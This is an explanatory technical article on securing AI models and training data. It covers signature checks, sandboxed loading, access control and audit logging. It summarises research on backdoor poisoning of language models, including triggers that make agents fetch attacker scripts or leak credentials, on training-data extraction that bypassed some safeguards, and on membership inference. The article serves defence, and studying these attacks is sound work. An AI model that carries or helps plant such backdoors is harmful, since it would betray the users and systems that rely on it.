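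A successful signature check proves that the files match the ones that were signed and that the signer controlled the expected key or account, but not that the files are safe. A signed pickle can still run code, and a signed model can still have a backdoor from its training. Mir2k could have validly signed both the harmless templates and the malicious ones that replaced them. An intruder on the developer's training machine could also change the weights before anyone signs them.

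Sharma sums up the method on a slide as "Signed = Trusted", which goes too far. A signature shows who signed a model, but the user still has to decide whether to trust that person or company.

Signing is most useful against someone who changes a model after publication. If an attacker steals a developer's hub token and replaces the weights, the old signature no longer matches, and the token alone doesn't let the attacker make a new one. The same check would catch altered weights from a conversion service like the one HiddenLayer attacked. However, a legitimate conversion also changes the files, so whoever converts a model needs to sign the new version.

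HiddenLayer, which helped develop the standard, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. If a publisher offers no signature, the next best check is a hash from the developer's own website.

### Loading the model in isolation

Loading a model in isolation is meant to limit the harm from any malicious code that the earlier checks missed. The isolated environment should contain nothing worth stealing, give the code nowhere to send data and prevent it from making permanent changes.

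The command below tests loading the model in Docker, which runs software in isolated containers. `reviewed` should hold the model, and `check.py` should load it with the safest available settings and make one prediction. The prediction matters because some malicious code runs only when someone uses the model. The image, here called `model-check`, should contain up-to-date loading libraries and no keys or tokens.

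```
docker run --rm --network none \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=1g \
  --user 65534:65534 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 16g --memory-swap 16g --cpus 4 --pids-limit 256 \
  --mount type=bind,src="$PWD/reviewed",dst=/model,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src="$PWD/check.py",dst=/check.py,readonly \
  -e HOME=/tmp -e HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 \
  model-check timeout 600 python /check.py
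```

The container has no network connection. It can read the model and the test script but can't change them, and it can write only to a temporary folder of up to 1 GB. User 65534 is an account with almost no permissions, and the two options after it prevent a program from gaining more. The remaining options limit memory, processor use, the number of processes and running time. Ali and Case set similar limits when they run suspicious models. A large model may need more memory or time than this example allows.

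| Measure | Earlier attacks that it contains | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| No network | The Rapid7 files that download malware; reverse shells; the Keras `StringLookup` web request; the kernel download in CVE-2026-4372 | Code inside the model's own files can still run |
| No credentials | Theft of cloud keys, as in the Hugging Face intrusion; theft of the conversion bot's token | Code can read anything else in the container |
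| Read-only files, with only the model folder shared | The Keras `get_file` attack that plants a login key; leaks of local files through HDF5; changes that affect the next user's load | Code can change the model in memory |
| Unprivileged account | Attempts to replace system programs or install a permanent backdoor | A flaw in the operating system may give the code more rights |
| Resource limits | The tiny GGUF file that makes Ollama exhaust the server's memory; cryptocurrency mining | The load may crash or use its full allowance |

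These measures work best together. In the Keras HDF5 leaks, for instance, an attacker could get stolen data out inside a re-saved model without a network connection, but would get nothing of value if the container held no private files.

A container shares its host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so malicious code that exploits a kernel flaw can escape the container and take over the machine. A disposable virtual machine is safer for a stranger's pickle file, or any file that a scanner has flagged, because it runs its own kernel. The first load should also use the CPU rather than a graphics card, since access to the card exposes the host's graphics driver to the untrusted code.

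An uneventful test doesn't prove a model is harmless, because malicious code can stay inactive until it reaches its target. The system that eventually runs the model should therefore keep as many of these restrictions as its work allows. A text classifier, for example, rarely needs access to the internet or the company's shared folders. Isolation doesn't protect against wrong or manipulative answers that people or other programs act on outside the container.

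### Steps for a downloaded model

The cheap checks that run no code from the model come first.

| Step | What to do | When to reject the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose | Find the original developer's repository and prefer safetensors. Download one fixed version without loading it. | The account imitates a known developer, or a safer copy of the same model exists elsewhere |
| 2. Verify | Check the signature against the expected signer, or the hash against one from the developer's own site. | The check fails, or the signer is someone else |
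| 3. Inspect | List the files, then read the code, configuration and chat template. Check that the sizes make sense. | Nobody can explain a program, a hidden instruction or a link to another repository |
| 4. Scan | Run an up-to-date scanner that supports the format. Record an alarm, no alarm or a failed scan. | The scanner raises an alarm that nobody can explain from the library's source code |
| 5. Isolate | Load the model under the restrictions above and make one prediction. | The model tries to reach the network, start another program or read files it doesn't need |
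| 6. Approve | Record the hashes of the tested files and use exactly those files. | The hashes change before deployment |

The team should reject the model at the first result that falls in the right-hand column. A clean scan or an uneventful isolated load doesn't make up for a failed signature check or a suspicious file. A missing signature or a scan that didn't complete leaves a question open but doesn't point to an attack. In that case, the team can continue if the other checks are sound, but should use a virtual machine for step 5 and keep the model away from sensitive data afterwards.

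Some suspicious results have harmless causes. An interrupted download can make a hash check fail, and a library may try to fetch a missing file during the isolated load. The team can reasonably download the same version again or supply the missing file, then repeat the check once. If the problem remains, the team should leave the restrictions on, keep the file for investigation and report it to the hub.

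## What reading or altering training data makes possible

Read access to training data lets someone copy it, and write access lets them change what a future model learns. People often have one without the other. An analyst may be able to read customer records but not edit them, while the author of a public web page can add text to a training set they will never see.

Read access and write access to training data need different controls. Reading a file doesn't change it, so comparing hashes won't reveal a theft, and the owner can't take back a copy. Altering a file changes its hash, and the owner can restore an earlier version. But the hash will still match if someone recorded it after poisoned examples were added. Restoring the data also doesn't repair a model already trained on the altered version.

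### What a reader can take

A company that fine-tunes a model on its support conversations may put names, addresses and complaints into the training set. Internal documents can add trade secrets such as source code or prices. Exposing licensed text may breach a contract, since a publisher may allow a developer to train on its archive but not to share it.

The examples that shape a model's behaviour are also valuable. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) call them alignment data, meaning small, targeted sets that developers use to improve a model's safety, mathematics or reasoning. A rival who reads them can skip much of the work of creating them. Someone who wants to misuse the model can study which requests it was trained to refuse, then look for harmful ones the examples don't cover.

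### Poisoning with 250 documents

An attacker with write access to training data can plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a certain trigger appears in its input and behave normally otherwise. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is an enormous amount of text, so the attack seemed less practical as models grew.

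The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in October 2025. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models received more text, normally about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination of settings.

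The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure it, the researchers used perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text had clearly deteriorated. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents were a tiny share of the data:

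```
training text     13 billion x 20 tokens     = 260 billion tokens
poisoned text     250 x 1,680 tokens         = 420,000 tokens
poisoned share    420,000 / 260 billion      = 0.00016%
```

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the study didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The company also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training set, not writing 250 documents.

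Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied that difficulty in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They looked at public discussion features on websites, which let strangers add text to pages they don't own, and developed a way to estimate whether such text survives web crawling and developers' later filtering. They conclude that these features are a feasible route into training data.

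A 2025 result showed that 250 poisoned documents could make a model write gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that writing gibberish is very different from stealing data. The 2025 result makes poisoning more plausible, but it doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of leaking information.

### Tests of a more harmful backdoor

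A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor that makes an agent download and run a script from an attacker's server. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, with poisoned text making up 0.1% of the data. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that use a computer's command line.

One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could come up in ordinary work. The other was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

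| Parameters | Ordinary file path | Planted rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also did as well as clean models on ordinary capability tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

However, a share of 0.1% means roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare string, compared with 20.0% in the matching run at 0.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run. A few thousand documents can therefore have an effect that survives later training, but there is no evidence that 250 are enough for a reliable backdoor of this kind. The main experiment can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents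 matters more, because every model was trained on the same amount of text.

Larger models don't always retain a backdoor better. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), one method's backdoor had up to 91% persistence after clean-up training in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 4% in one with 1.5 billion.

### Why fine-tuning data is more exposed

Each example has more influence in a small dataset. One example in a fine-tuning set of 10,000 makes up 0.01% of the data, about 15,000 times the share of one average poisoned document in the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Developers often train on fine-tuning data several times, and there may be little later training to weaken what the model learns from it.

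Fine-tuning data is also easier to target. Someone who can edit the file knows the changes will reach the model, while the author of a web page can't be sure a developer will collect it. Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often gather fine-tuning data and that an attacker might infiltrate them, though researchers have studied less how practical this would be.

A small share of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

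Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, found the same in 161 fine-tuning runs with a 4-billion-parameter model. Their backdoor made an agent send out a user's credentials while doing its normal work. Runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, but it became common from about 1,000. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. These runs had nearly identical training loss, the error score that developers watch during training, so the loss gave no warning.

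These thresholds apply only to the behaviours and models in each test. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested sets of 3 to 50 poisoned examples on a 7-billion-parameter model, training only a small set of added weights called an adapter. This model needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion parameters. A developer therefore can't assume that any particular number of poisoned examples is safe, and adding clean data is a poor substitute for finding and removing the poisoned examples.

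### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

Someone barred from the training data may still learn part of it from the model, because training stores information about the data in the weights. For example, a company might deny an employee access to its customer records but let that employee question a chatbot trained on those records.

Memorisation means that the weights encode a particular training text, so the model gives that text an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce memorised text. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained only on the records of one clinic's patients, a successful attack would reveal that a person was a patient there.

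A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × ...

If each token in a 50-token passage has a 90% chance of being generated, the chance of getting the exact passage is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so it would appear about once in 200 attempts.

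A model can also reproduce a training text that it hasn't memorised, because the words are predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training texts with similar texts from outside the training data. In a test on Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, completed 7.54% of ten-token passages from its training data and 1.84% of comparable passages from outside it. Predictable wording therefore probably accounts for roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions (1.84 / 7.54 ≈ 24%).

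The same comparison can reveal memorised text that nobody could extract in practice. For some 50-token passages from books, a probability of only 10^-27 that Llama 3.1 70B would generate the passage was high enough to show that the model had memorised it. Cooper and colleagues therefore call memorised text extractable only if the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

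### Recovering books and fine-tuning examples

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening passage and asked it to continue. They measured the result as

near-verbatim recall = words in long matching passages / words in the whole book

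and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two.

Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them, and the figures don't cover newer models. The researchers mostly chose books that an earlier study had found to be highly memorised and that are widely available in common training datasets. The results show that safeguards did not reliably stop the models from outputting memorised text, but they provide little evidence about the risk to a customer record that appears once in the training data.

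Models can also leak their fine-tuning examples. Barbero and colleagues generated a million texts with OLMo 2 13B and searched for the closest match to each among its 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples, comparing meanings as well as characters. In one case, the model reproduced a mathematics question with different answer options. The two versions scored 0.986 out of 1 for similarity of meaning but only 0.699 for matching characters. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching would have missed at least 90% of the recoverable data.

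The researchers also trained another model on the recovered data and regained a meaningful part of the original model's performance, so the leak could help a competitor. Their method requires control over prompt formatting, which users of closed models don't normally have. Similarity of meaning is also weaker evidence of memorisation than a long exact match, because many mathematics exercises resemble each other.

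A model that refuses to recite its training data may still contain it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT, after fine-tuning through its public interface, produced pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had memorised in earlier training.

The publisher of a base model may also be able to steal data from people who fine-tune it. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) shows how a publisher can plant a backdoor that makes the fine-tuned model reveal the private queries in the fine-tuning data. The publisher then only needs to be able to prompt the fine-tuned model.

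### How well membership inference works

Researchers disagree about how much membership inference threatens large models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that these models learn from huge datasets in only a few passes, so each record leaves a weak trace. Yet several studies reported strong results, with an AUC of about 0.8. AUC is the chance that an attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random record from outside the training data, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

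Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, explain that those results may be misleading because the studies used texts from after the model's training cutoff as their examples of text outside the training data. An attack could therefore succeed by recognising newer writing. In controlled tests, the attacks often did little better than guessing.

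The attacks might still have been too weak. The strongest methods train many reference models, some with a given record and some without it, and compare how the two groups respond to it. This is normally too expensive for language models, but Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 of them, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Against models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Training repeatedly on the same data raised the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

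Membership inference seems to work on language models, but poorly under normal pre-training conditions, and an attacker without reference models would probably do worse. The tests only covered models of up to 1 billion parameters, so they don't settle the question for frontier models. Newer attacks also combine weak signals from many records to judge whether a whole dataset was used, which could help a publisher check whether a model was trained on its archive. Fine-tuned models deserve more caution because developers often train on the same data several times.

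Membership inference determines whether a record was in a model's training data, while extraction gets the model to output the record. Resistance to one doesn't show resistance to the other. In a study by Hayes and colleagues, a membership inference attack was right about 713 of the 1,000 records it most strongly identified as training data. But extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A privacy test should therefore cover both attacks.

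### Deduplication and differential privacy

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that extracting training text from a model becomes easier as models grow and as the text appears more often in the data. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) cites studies in which deduplication, the removal of repeated texts before training, reduced word-for-word copying.

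Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same hash. Finding near-copies takes more computation, and a loose definition of "near" can remove useful text, such as different versions of a program. Deduplication also doesn't guarantee protection for a record that appears only once, and training for several passes over the data brings back some of the repetition. In one test by Hayes and colleagues, two passes over half of a dataset gave a membership inference AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one pass over all of it.

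Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the trained model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record, and let S be any set of possible results. A training method M is differentially private if

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Here ε sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values give stronger protection, while δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, e^ε is about 2.72. A membership test that wrongly flags 1% of outside records as training data can then correctly identify at most 2.72% of training records. If ε is 8, e^ε is about 2,981, and the formula no longer limits that test.

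The usual method of differentially private training calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. Handling examples separately takes more memory and time. The noise also makes the model less accurate, especially on rare facts and small groups, because few examples support them. More training data can make up for some of this loss.

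The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a customer has 20 records and the method protects each one separately, the limit for that customer may be as weak as 20 × ε. For the same reason, differential privacy with an ε of 1 gives no useful guarantee against an attack that uses 250 poisoned documents.

Neither method helps if someone can read the dataset itself, so access controls are still necessary. If a model doesn't need a private record, leaving it out of training is easier and safer than trying to hide it afterwards.

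### Harms by type of data

Human feedback consists of people's ratings or corrections of a model's answers. Developers may use it to train a preference model, which scores answers during later training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that preference models can encode hidden policies and that poisoned examples can teach a model to comply with unsafe requests in certain contexts.

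An evaluation set can't reliably measure what a model can do if the model has already seen the answers. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI retracted SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, after finding that frontier models reproduced its reference solutions almost word for word.

| Type of data | Harm from reading it | Harm from altering it |
|---|---|---|
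| Public web text | Little from any single page, but the full collection can reveal a developer's sources and filters and bring scattered personal details together | Backdoors or false claims, planted by people with no access to the developer's systems |
| Licensed text | Copies that break the licence and reduce the value of the owner's work | False passages that the developer trusts because of where they came from |
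| Customer records | Loss of privacy, fraud, and exposure of trade secrets | Wrong answers about customers, or a backdoor in a model with access to their accounts |
| Human feedback | Exposure of raters' opinions and of the rules for refusing requests; a shortcut for competitors | A model that accepts harmful requests or favours a particular product or view |
| Evaluation sets | Scores that overstate ability, because developers can train a model on the answers | An unsafe model that passes, or a good one that fails |

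## Restricting access to training and fine-tuning data

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. To apply it to training data, an organization first has to find the copies, because it can't restrict access to ones it doesn't know about.

On 22 May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI published joint guidance on protecting this data with cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

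NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends ten practices, including tracking where data came from, signing every change, sorting data by sensitivity, encrypting it and deleting it securely. The item on access control is four sentences long and cites a general catalogue of security controls for the details. An organisation that follows the guidance therefore still has to decide who may read each dataset, for how long and in what form.

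### Listing, assigning and classifying the datasets

The first step is to list every dataset and its copies, including tokenised text and cached results. An engineer may have downloaded a sample to a laptop, a cleaning program may have saved a second version, and the nightly backup may have stored both. To find these copies, the team can search its storage accounts for large files, check which paths past training runs read from, and ask the people who started those runs.

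The inventory should record who can access each location. In October 2026, Cybernews' *AI aggregator leak exposed sex doll support chats and 18 million files* reported that 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, had left 17.6 million files in a publicly accessible Azure storage bucket. The files included over 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and birth dates. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had downloaded anything.

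The exposed files belonged to 302.ai's users, and nothing suggests that the company was training on them. But companies often build fine-tuning sets from chat logs and keep them in the same kind of storage. The restriction on public access failed in this case. Cloud providers let an administrator block public access for a whole account, which is safer than relying on whoever sets up each bucket to block it.

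Each dataset needs an owner who approves read access and changes, and decides when to delete it. A named person with a deputy works better than a team, where everyone can assume someone else is responsible. The engineers who train on the data know best what they need, but they have a reason to approve their own requests. For customer conversations, the head of support is a better owner than they are, because the head of support knows what the company promised its customers.

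The owner then classifies the dataset by how much harm its exposure or alteration would cause. Three classes are usually enough, since people apply a longer list inconsistently. Here is how the inventory might look for a company with five datasets.

| Dataset | Owner | Class | Copies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected web text | Head of data collection | Internal | Shared store, backup |
| Licensed news archive | Licensing manager | Confidential | Shared store, the drive the publisher sent |
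| 50,000 customer conversations | Head of support | Restricted | Shared store, help-desk system, an analyst's laptop |
| Ratings of model answers | Head of fine-tuning | Confidential | Shared store, the labelling contractor's platform |
| Evaluation questions | Head of testing | Restricted | Shared store, an old notebook |

The NSA advises giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. It makes sense to give a model's weights the same classification as its training data, because models can memorise training records and anyone allowed to query the model may be able to read some of them. The drawback is that nearly everything the company trains may end up with the highest classification. To release a model more widely, the owner can lower its classification after someone has tested the model for memorised records.

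### Moving the data to a dedicated environment

Non-public data belongs on storage and machines that the company uses only for training, with separate accounts and no open route to the internet. Staff connect through a remote session and can't download files to their laptops. A second person approves any export. Staff install software packages from an internal collection of checked versions. These controls slow work, especially when a researcher needs a new package, so someone has to be available to check requests.

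Inside the environment, the team can give each project its own copy of a dataset or let all projects read from a shared store. With separate copies, projects run quickly and one project's changes can't disrupt another's work, but each copy needs its own permissions, logs and deletion date. A shared store needs only one set of these controls, but one wrong setting can expose everything in it. A good compromise is a shared store of fixed, read-only versions. A training job can keep a temporary copy on its own machine for speed and delete that copy when the job finishes.

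Encryption at rest makes files on disk unreadable without a key. It adds little overhead and protects the data if a drive is stolen or badly discarded. But the storage system decrypts the files for anyone with permission to read them, so encryption doesn't stop a dishonest user with that permission or an intruder using their account. Having different administrators control the keys and the storage at least prevents one of them from opening everything alone.

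Confidential computing also protects data while a program is using it. The processor sets aside an area of memory, called an enclave, that the cloud company's administrators and the machine's main operating system can't read. The hardware signs a report identifying the program running in the enclave, which the data owner can check before releasing the decryption key. Confidential computing requires processors that support it, can slow training and makes faults harder to investigate. A program inside the enclave can still leak the data if someone wrote it to do so.

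The NSA recommends encrypting data in storage, in transit and during processing, and using enclaves. A company that trains on its own machines is usually better off starting with encryption in storage and in transit. Confidential computing, which uses enclaves to protect data during processing, is more useful to a hospital that trains on a rented server and doesn't want the server's operator to see patients' records.

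### Bringing in datasets from outside

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face went through dataset processing, so datasets from outside need isolation too. The team should open them on a disposable machine with no credentials and no access to the training environment, and should not run any loading scripts that come with them. It can then convert the records to a simple format, such as plain text or JSON, and copy only the converted file into the training environment.

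Training data on an isolated machine may still be poisoned. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and the files at those addresses can change after the list is compiled. In an attack called split-view poisoning, the attacker buys an expired domain on the list and puts different content there. The NSA reports that buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M, a dataset of images and captions.

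A hash of each original file lets the downloader discard any file that has changed. This check also discards pages with harmless edits, so the dataset shrinks as it ages.

Hashes don't help if the attacker changes the content before the collector records it. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so someone can make a false edit just before the copy is made, leaving other editors no time to notice. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It advises using copies that a trusted party has checked, and suggests that Wikipedia vary the order in which it copies pages or hold back edits until someone has reviewed them.

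Text scraped from the open web may have no trusted original to compare it with. The NSA recommends that organisations without the resources to check such data avoid it for now. That is realistic for a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents, but hardly for a developer that needs trillions of words. Such a developer can favour information that appears on many independent sites, though this also removes accurate text published on only one site.

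### Granting people access

A role groups the permissions a job requires, so employees can receive them together when they start the job and lose them when they leave it. But roles tend to grow as people add permissions for unusual cases. Individual grants are more precise but easy to forget. A simple way to combine the two approaches is to create one reader role for each dataset, with a short list of named members and an end date for each person's access.

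The system should remove access automatically on the date the grant expires. A thirty-day grant suits many projects, while a single day may be enough to investigate a fault. If grants are too short, the owner receives so many renewal requests that they start approving them out of habit.

Many people don't need raw access, meaning the ability to open individual records. They can use a query tool that returns only totals to find out how many conversations are in Spanish, or how many contain an email address. But someone judging whether the answers are polite needs to read them.

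Totals can still reveal a person's details. Suppose an analyst asks for the refunds paid to 100 customers, then asks again about the same group without Ms Lee:

```
refunds to 100 customers              $5,230
refunds to the 99 without Ms Lee      $5,110
refund to Ms Lee                        $120
```

A rule that every group must have at least 50 people would allow both queries. Applying differential privacy to the totals limits what the analyst can learn. Another option is data masking, which the NSA recommends where possible. It replaces names and other sensitive details with realistic false ones, so people can read the conversations without learning who took part. Automatic masking may miss unusual details, such as a rare illness that identifies someone.

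Meta's Model Capability Initiative illustrates the risk of not restricting access to training data by role. From April 2026, the programme recorded US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train AI models. According to The Standard's *Meta to pause internal mouse-tracking tech while examining data security issues*, Meta announced a pause in June after an employee reported that all staff could access the data. The data included private conversations, full prompts and information about people's performance.

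Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data, which is reassuring only if the company keeps reliable records of who reads it. Reuters had reported in May that the programme stored data unencrypted, but encryption would not have helped if every employee's account could still open the files. The exposed data also included sensitivity ratings from 1 to 4, so the company had apparently classified at least some of it without restricting access accordingly.

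Collecting less would also have reduced the harm. Employees had worried that the programme would record passwords, immigration documents and card details, and over 1,800 signed a petition against it (Mathur, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). The programme was still suspended two months later, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the data.

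### Forty staff and five datasets

Suppose the company in the inventory example has 40 staff. If everyone can read everything, there are 200 read grants. If the owners name four readers for each dataset, 20 remain:

```
everyone reads everything    40 staff x 5 datasets      = 200 grants
named readers only            4 readers x 5 datasets    =  20 grants
```

Before the change, a thief who steals any employee's password can read all five datasets. Afterwards, a randomly chosen account can read 20 / 40 = 0.5 datasets on average. The risk also depends on how the company distributes the grants. If the same four people can read everything, one account in ten can read all five datasets and the rest can read none. If 20 different people each have one grant, half of the accounts can read one dataset each.

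Attackers look for the accounts with the most access, so it is usually better to divide access permissions among several people than to give them all to one. This means more people to train and more accounts to protect, and a very small team may not have enough suitable people to give read access to.

Time limits reduce exposure further. Suppose each of the 20 grants is active for only 60 days a year:

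```
everyone, all year        200 grants x 365 days = 73,000 grant-days
named readers, 60 days     20 grants x  60 days =  1,200 grant-days
```

That is about 1.6% of the original exposure. The count must also include everyone who can reach the data by other means. If six system administrators can open all five datasets, they hold another 30 grants, more than the named readers have. The company can require a second person's approval before an administrator opens a dataset, and have the system alert the dataset's owner.

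### Letting training jobs read the data

A training job has to read the whole dataset, but the person who starts it often doesn't. The job can run under a service account, which is an account for a program, with its own permissions. The job scheduler can give the program a key that expires when the job ends and only lets it read one version of one dataset and save checkpoints in one folder.

Running a training job under the researcher's own account is simpler than using a service account, and the log shows the researcher's name. But everyone who trains a model would need direct access to the data, and a malicious software package in the job could reach everything else the researcher can. If jobs run under a service account, the scheduler should record who submitted each one, or the log will show only that "training-job" read the data.

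Service accounts don't completely remove the need to trust researchers. Someone who controls the training code could make it print customer conversations in the error log or save them inside a checkpoint. The company can restrict where the job can write, limit the size of its logs, and have a second person approve the code. These controls make copying harder, but a checkpoint has to be large, so someone could still hide a small amount of text in one.

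### Reviewing changes to the data

Permission to read a dataset should not include permission to change it. Nobody, including the dataset's owner, should edit the approved version directly. Instead, contributors submit a new version to a separate area, where a reviewer can see which records they added, removed or altered. Once the reviewer approves the new version, the system makes it read-only and records its hash.

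The NSA recommends that whoever changes the data sign the change digitally, and that changes be recorded in an append-only ledger so that nobody can alter the data unnoticed. Before each training run, the program should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, the team should stop the run and examine the whole database.

Someone still has to judge the contents of a signed change. Reading every record is practical for a few hundred new examples. For larger additions, the reviewer can read a random sample. If a share p of the examples is poisoned, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is about

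1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an attacker has put 250 poisoned examples into a fine-tuning set of 10,000, which is 2.5% of the set. A reviewer who checks 100 examples at random has about a 92% chance of drawing at least one poisoned example. If the same 250 examples are in a set of one million, the chance falls to about 2.5%. The reviewer must also recognise the poisoned example, which may look ordinary.

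Sampling therefore works much better for small fine-tuning sets than for large collections. For a large addition, the reviewer can sample each source separately and read more records from new or unknown contributors. The NSA also recommends using programs to find statistically unusual records. These programs can catch crude attacks with little effort, but they may miss malicious examples that resemble normal data.

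If there are few poisoned examples, NSA also suggests adding clean data to outnumber them. Souly and colleagues' later fine-tuning experiments give little support for this.

Requiring a second person to approve every small correction can delay useful work, so the owner can let trusted staff fix spelling or formatting in batches and have someone review each batch before training. Programs that collect new data automatically should be able to write only to the submission area.

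### Logging reads and writes

The ledger in the joint guidance records only changes, so the company also needs to log reads. Each entry should give the time, the person or service account, the dataset version, the number of records and the machine that received them. The log should be stored in a system that neither the people who read the data nor the dataset's administrators can edit. If the log includes query text, it may contain personal details and needs the same protection as the dataset.

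One of the four people who can read the customer conversations could copy all of them. Suppose this reader normally checks about 180 records a day. The log might then show:

```
Mon 14:10  reader07  read  conversations-v12     180 records  review-vm-3
Tue 02:41  reader07  read  conversations-v12  50,000 records  review-vm-3
```

The second entry shows that the reader's account opened the entire dataset in the middle of the night. There may be a good explanation, such as a search for duplicates, so the owner should ask before assuming theft. A daily limit of 1,000 records would have stopped the download, whereas an alarm alone may go off after the download has finished.

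A thief could stay under the limit by copying 500 different records a day. Copying all 50,000 would take 100 days, and no single log entry would look unusual. The log system should therefore also count how many different records each person has opened in total. An access grant that ends after 30 days would limit this thief to 15,000 records, unless the owner renews it without checking the total.

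| What a reader could do | Log entry that would reveal it | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the dataset at once | One read of all 50,000 records | Where the copy went afterwards |
| Copy it slowly | A running total far above what the task needs | Copying that stays within the task's normal total |
| Photograph the screen | No special entry; only ordinary reads | The photographs |
| Lend the account to a colleague | A login from an unfamiliar device, or from two places at once | A colleague working at the reader's own desk |
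| Work out personal details from totals | Several queries about almost the same group | One person's details from a single pair of queries |
| Make a training job copy records | A job that writes unexpected files or unusually large logs | Text hidden in a checkpoint |

Even when the log can't reveal a theft, it can help investigators afterwards. If a photographed conversation appears online and the log identifies individual records, the company can check who opened that record. Investigators have far fewer people to check if there are four readers rather than 40.

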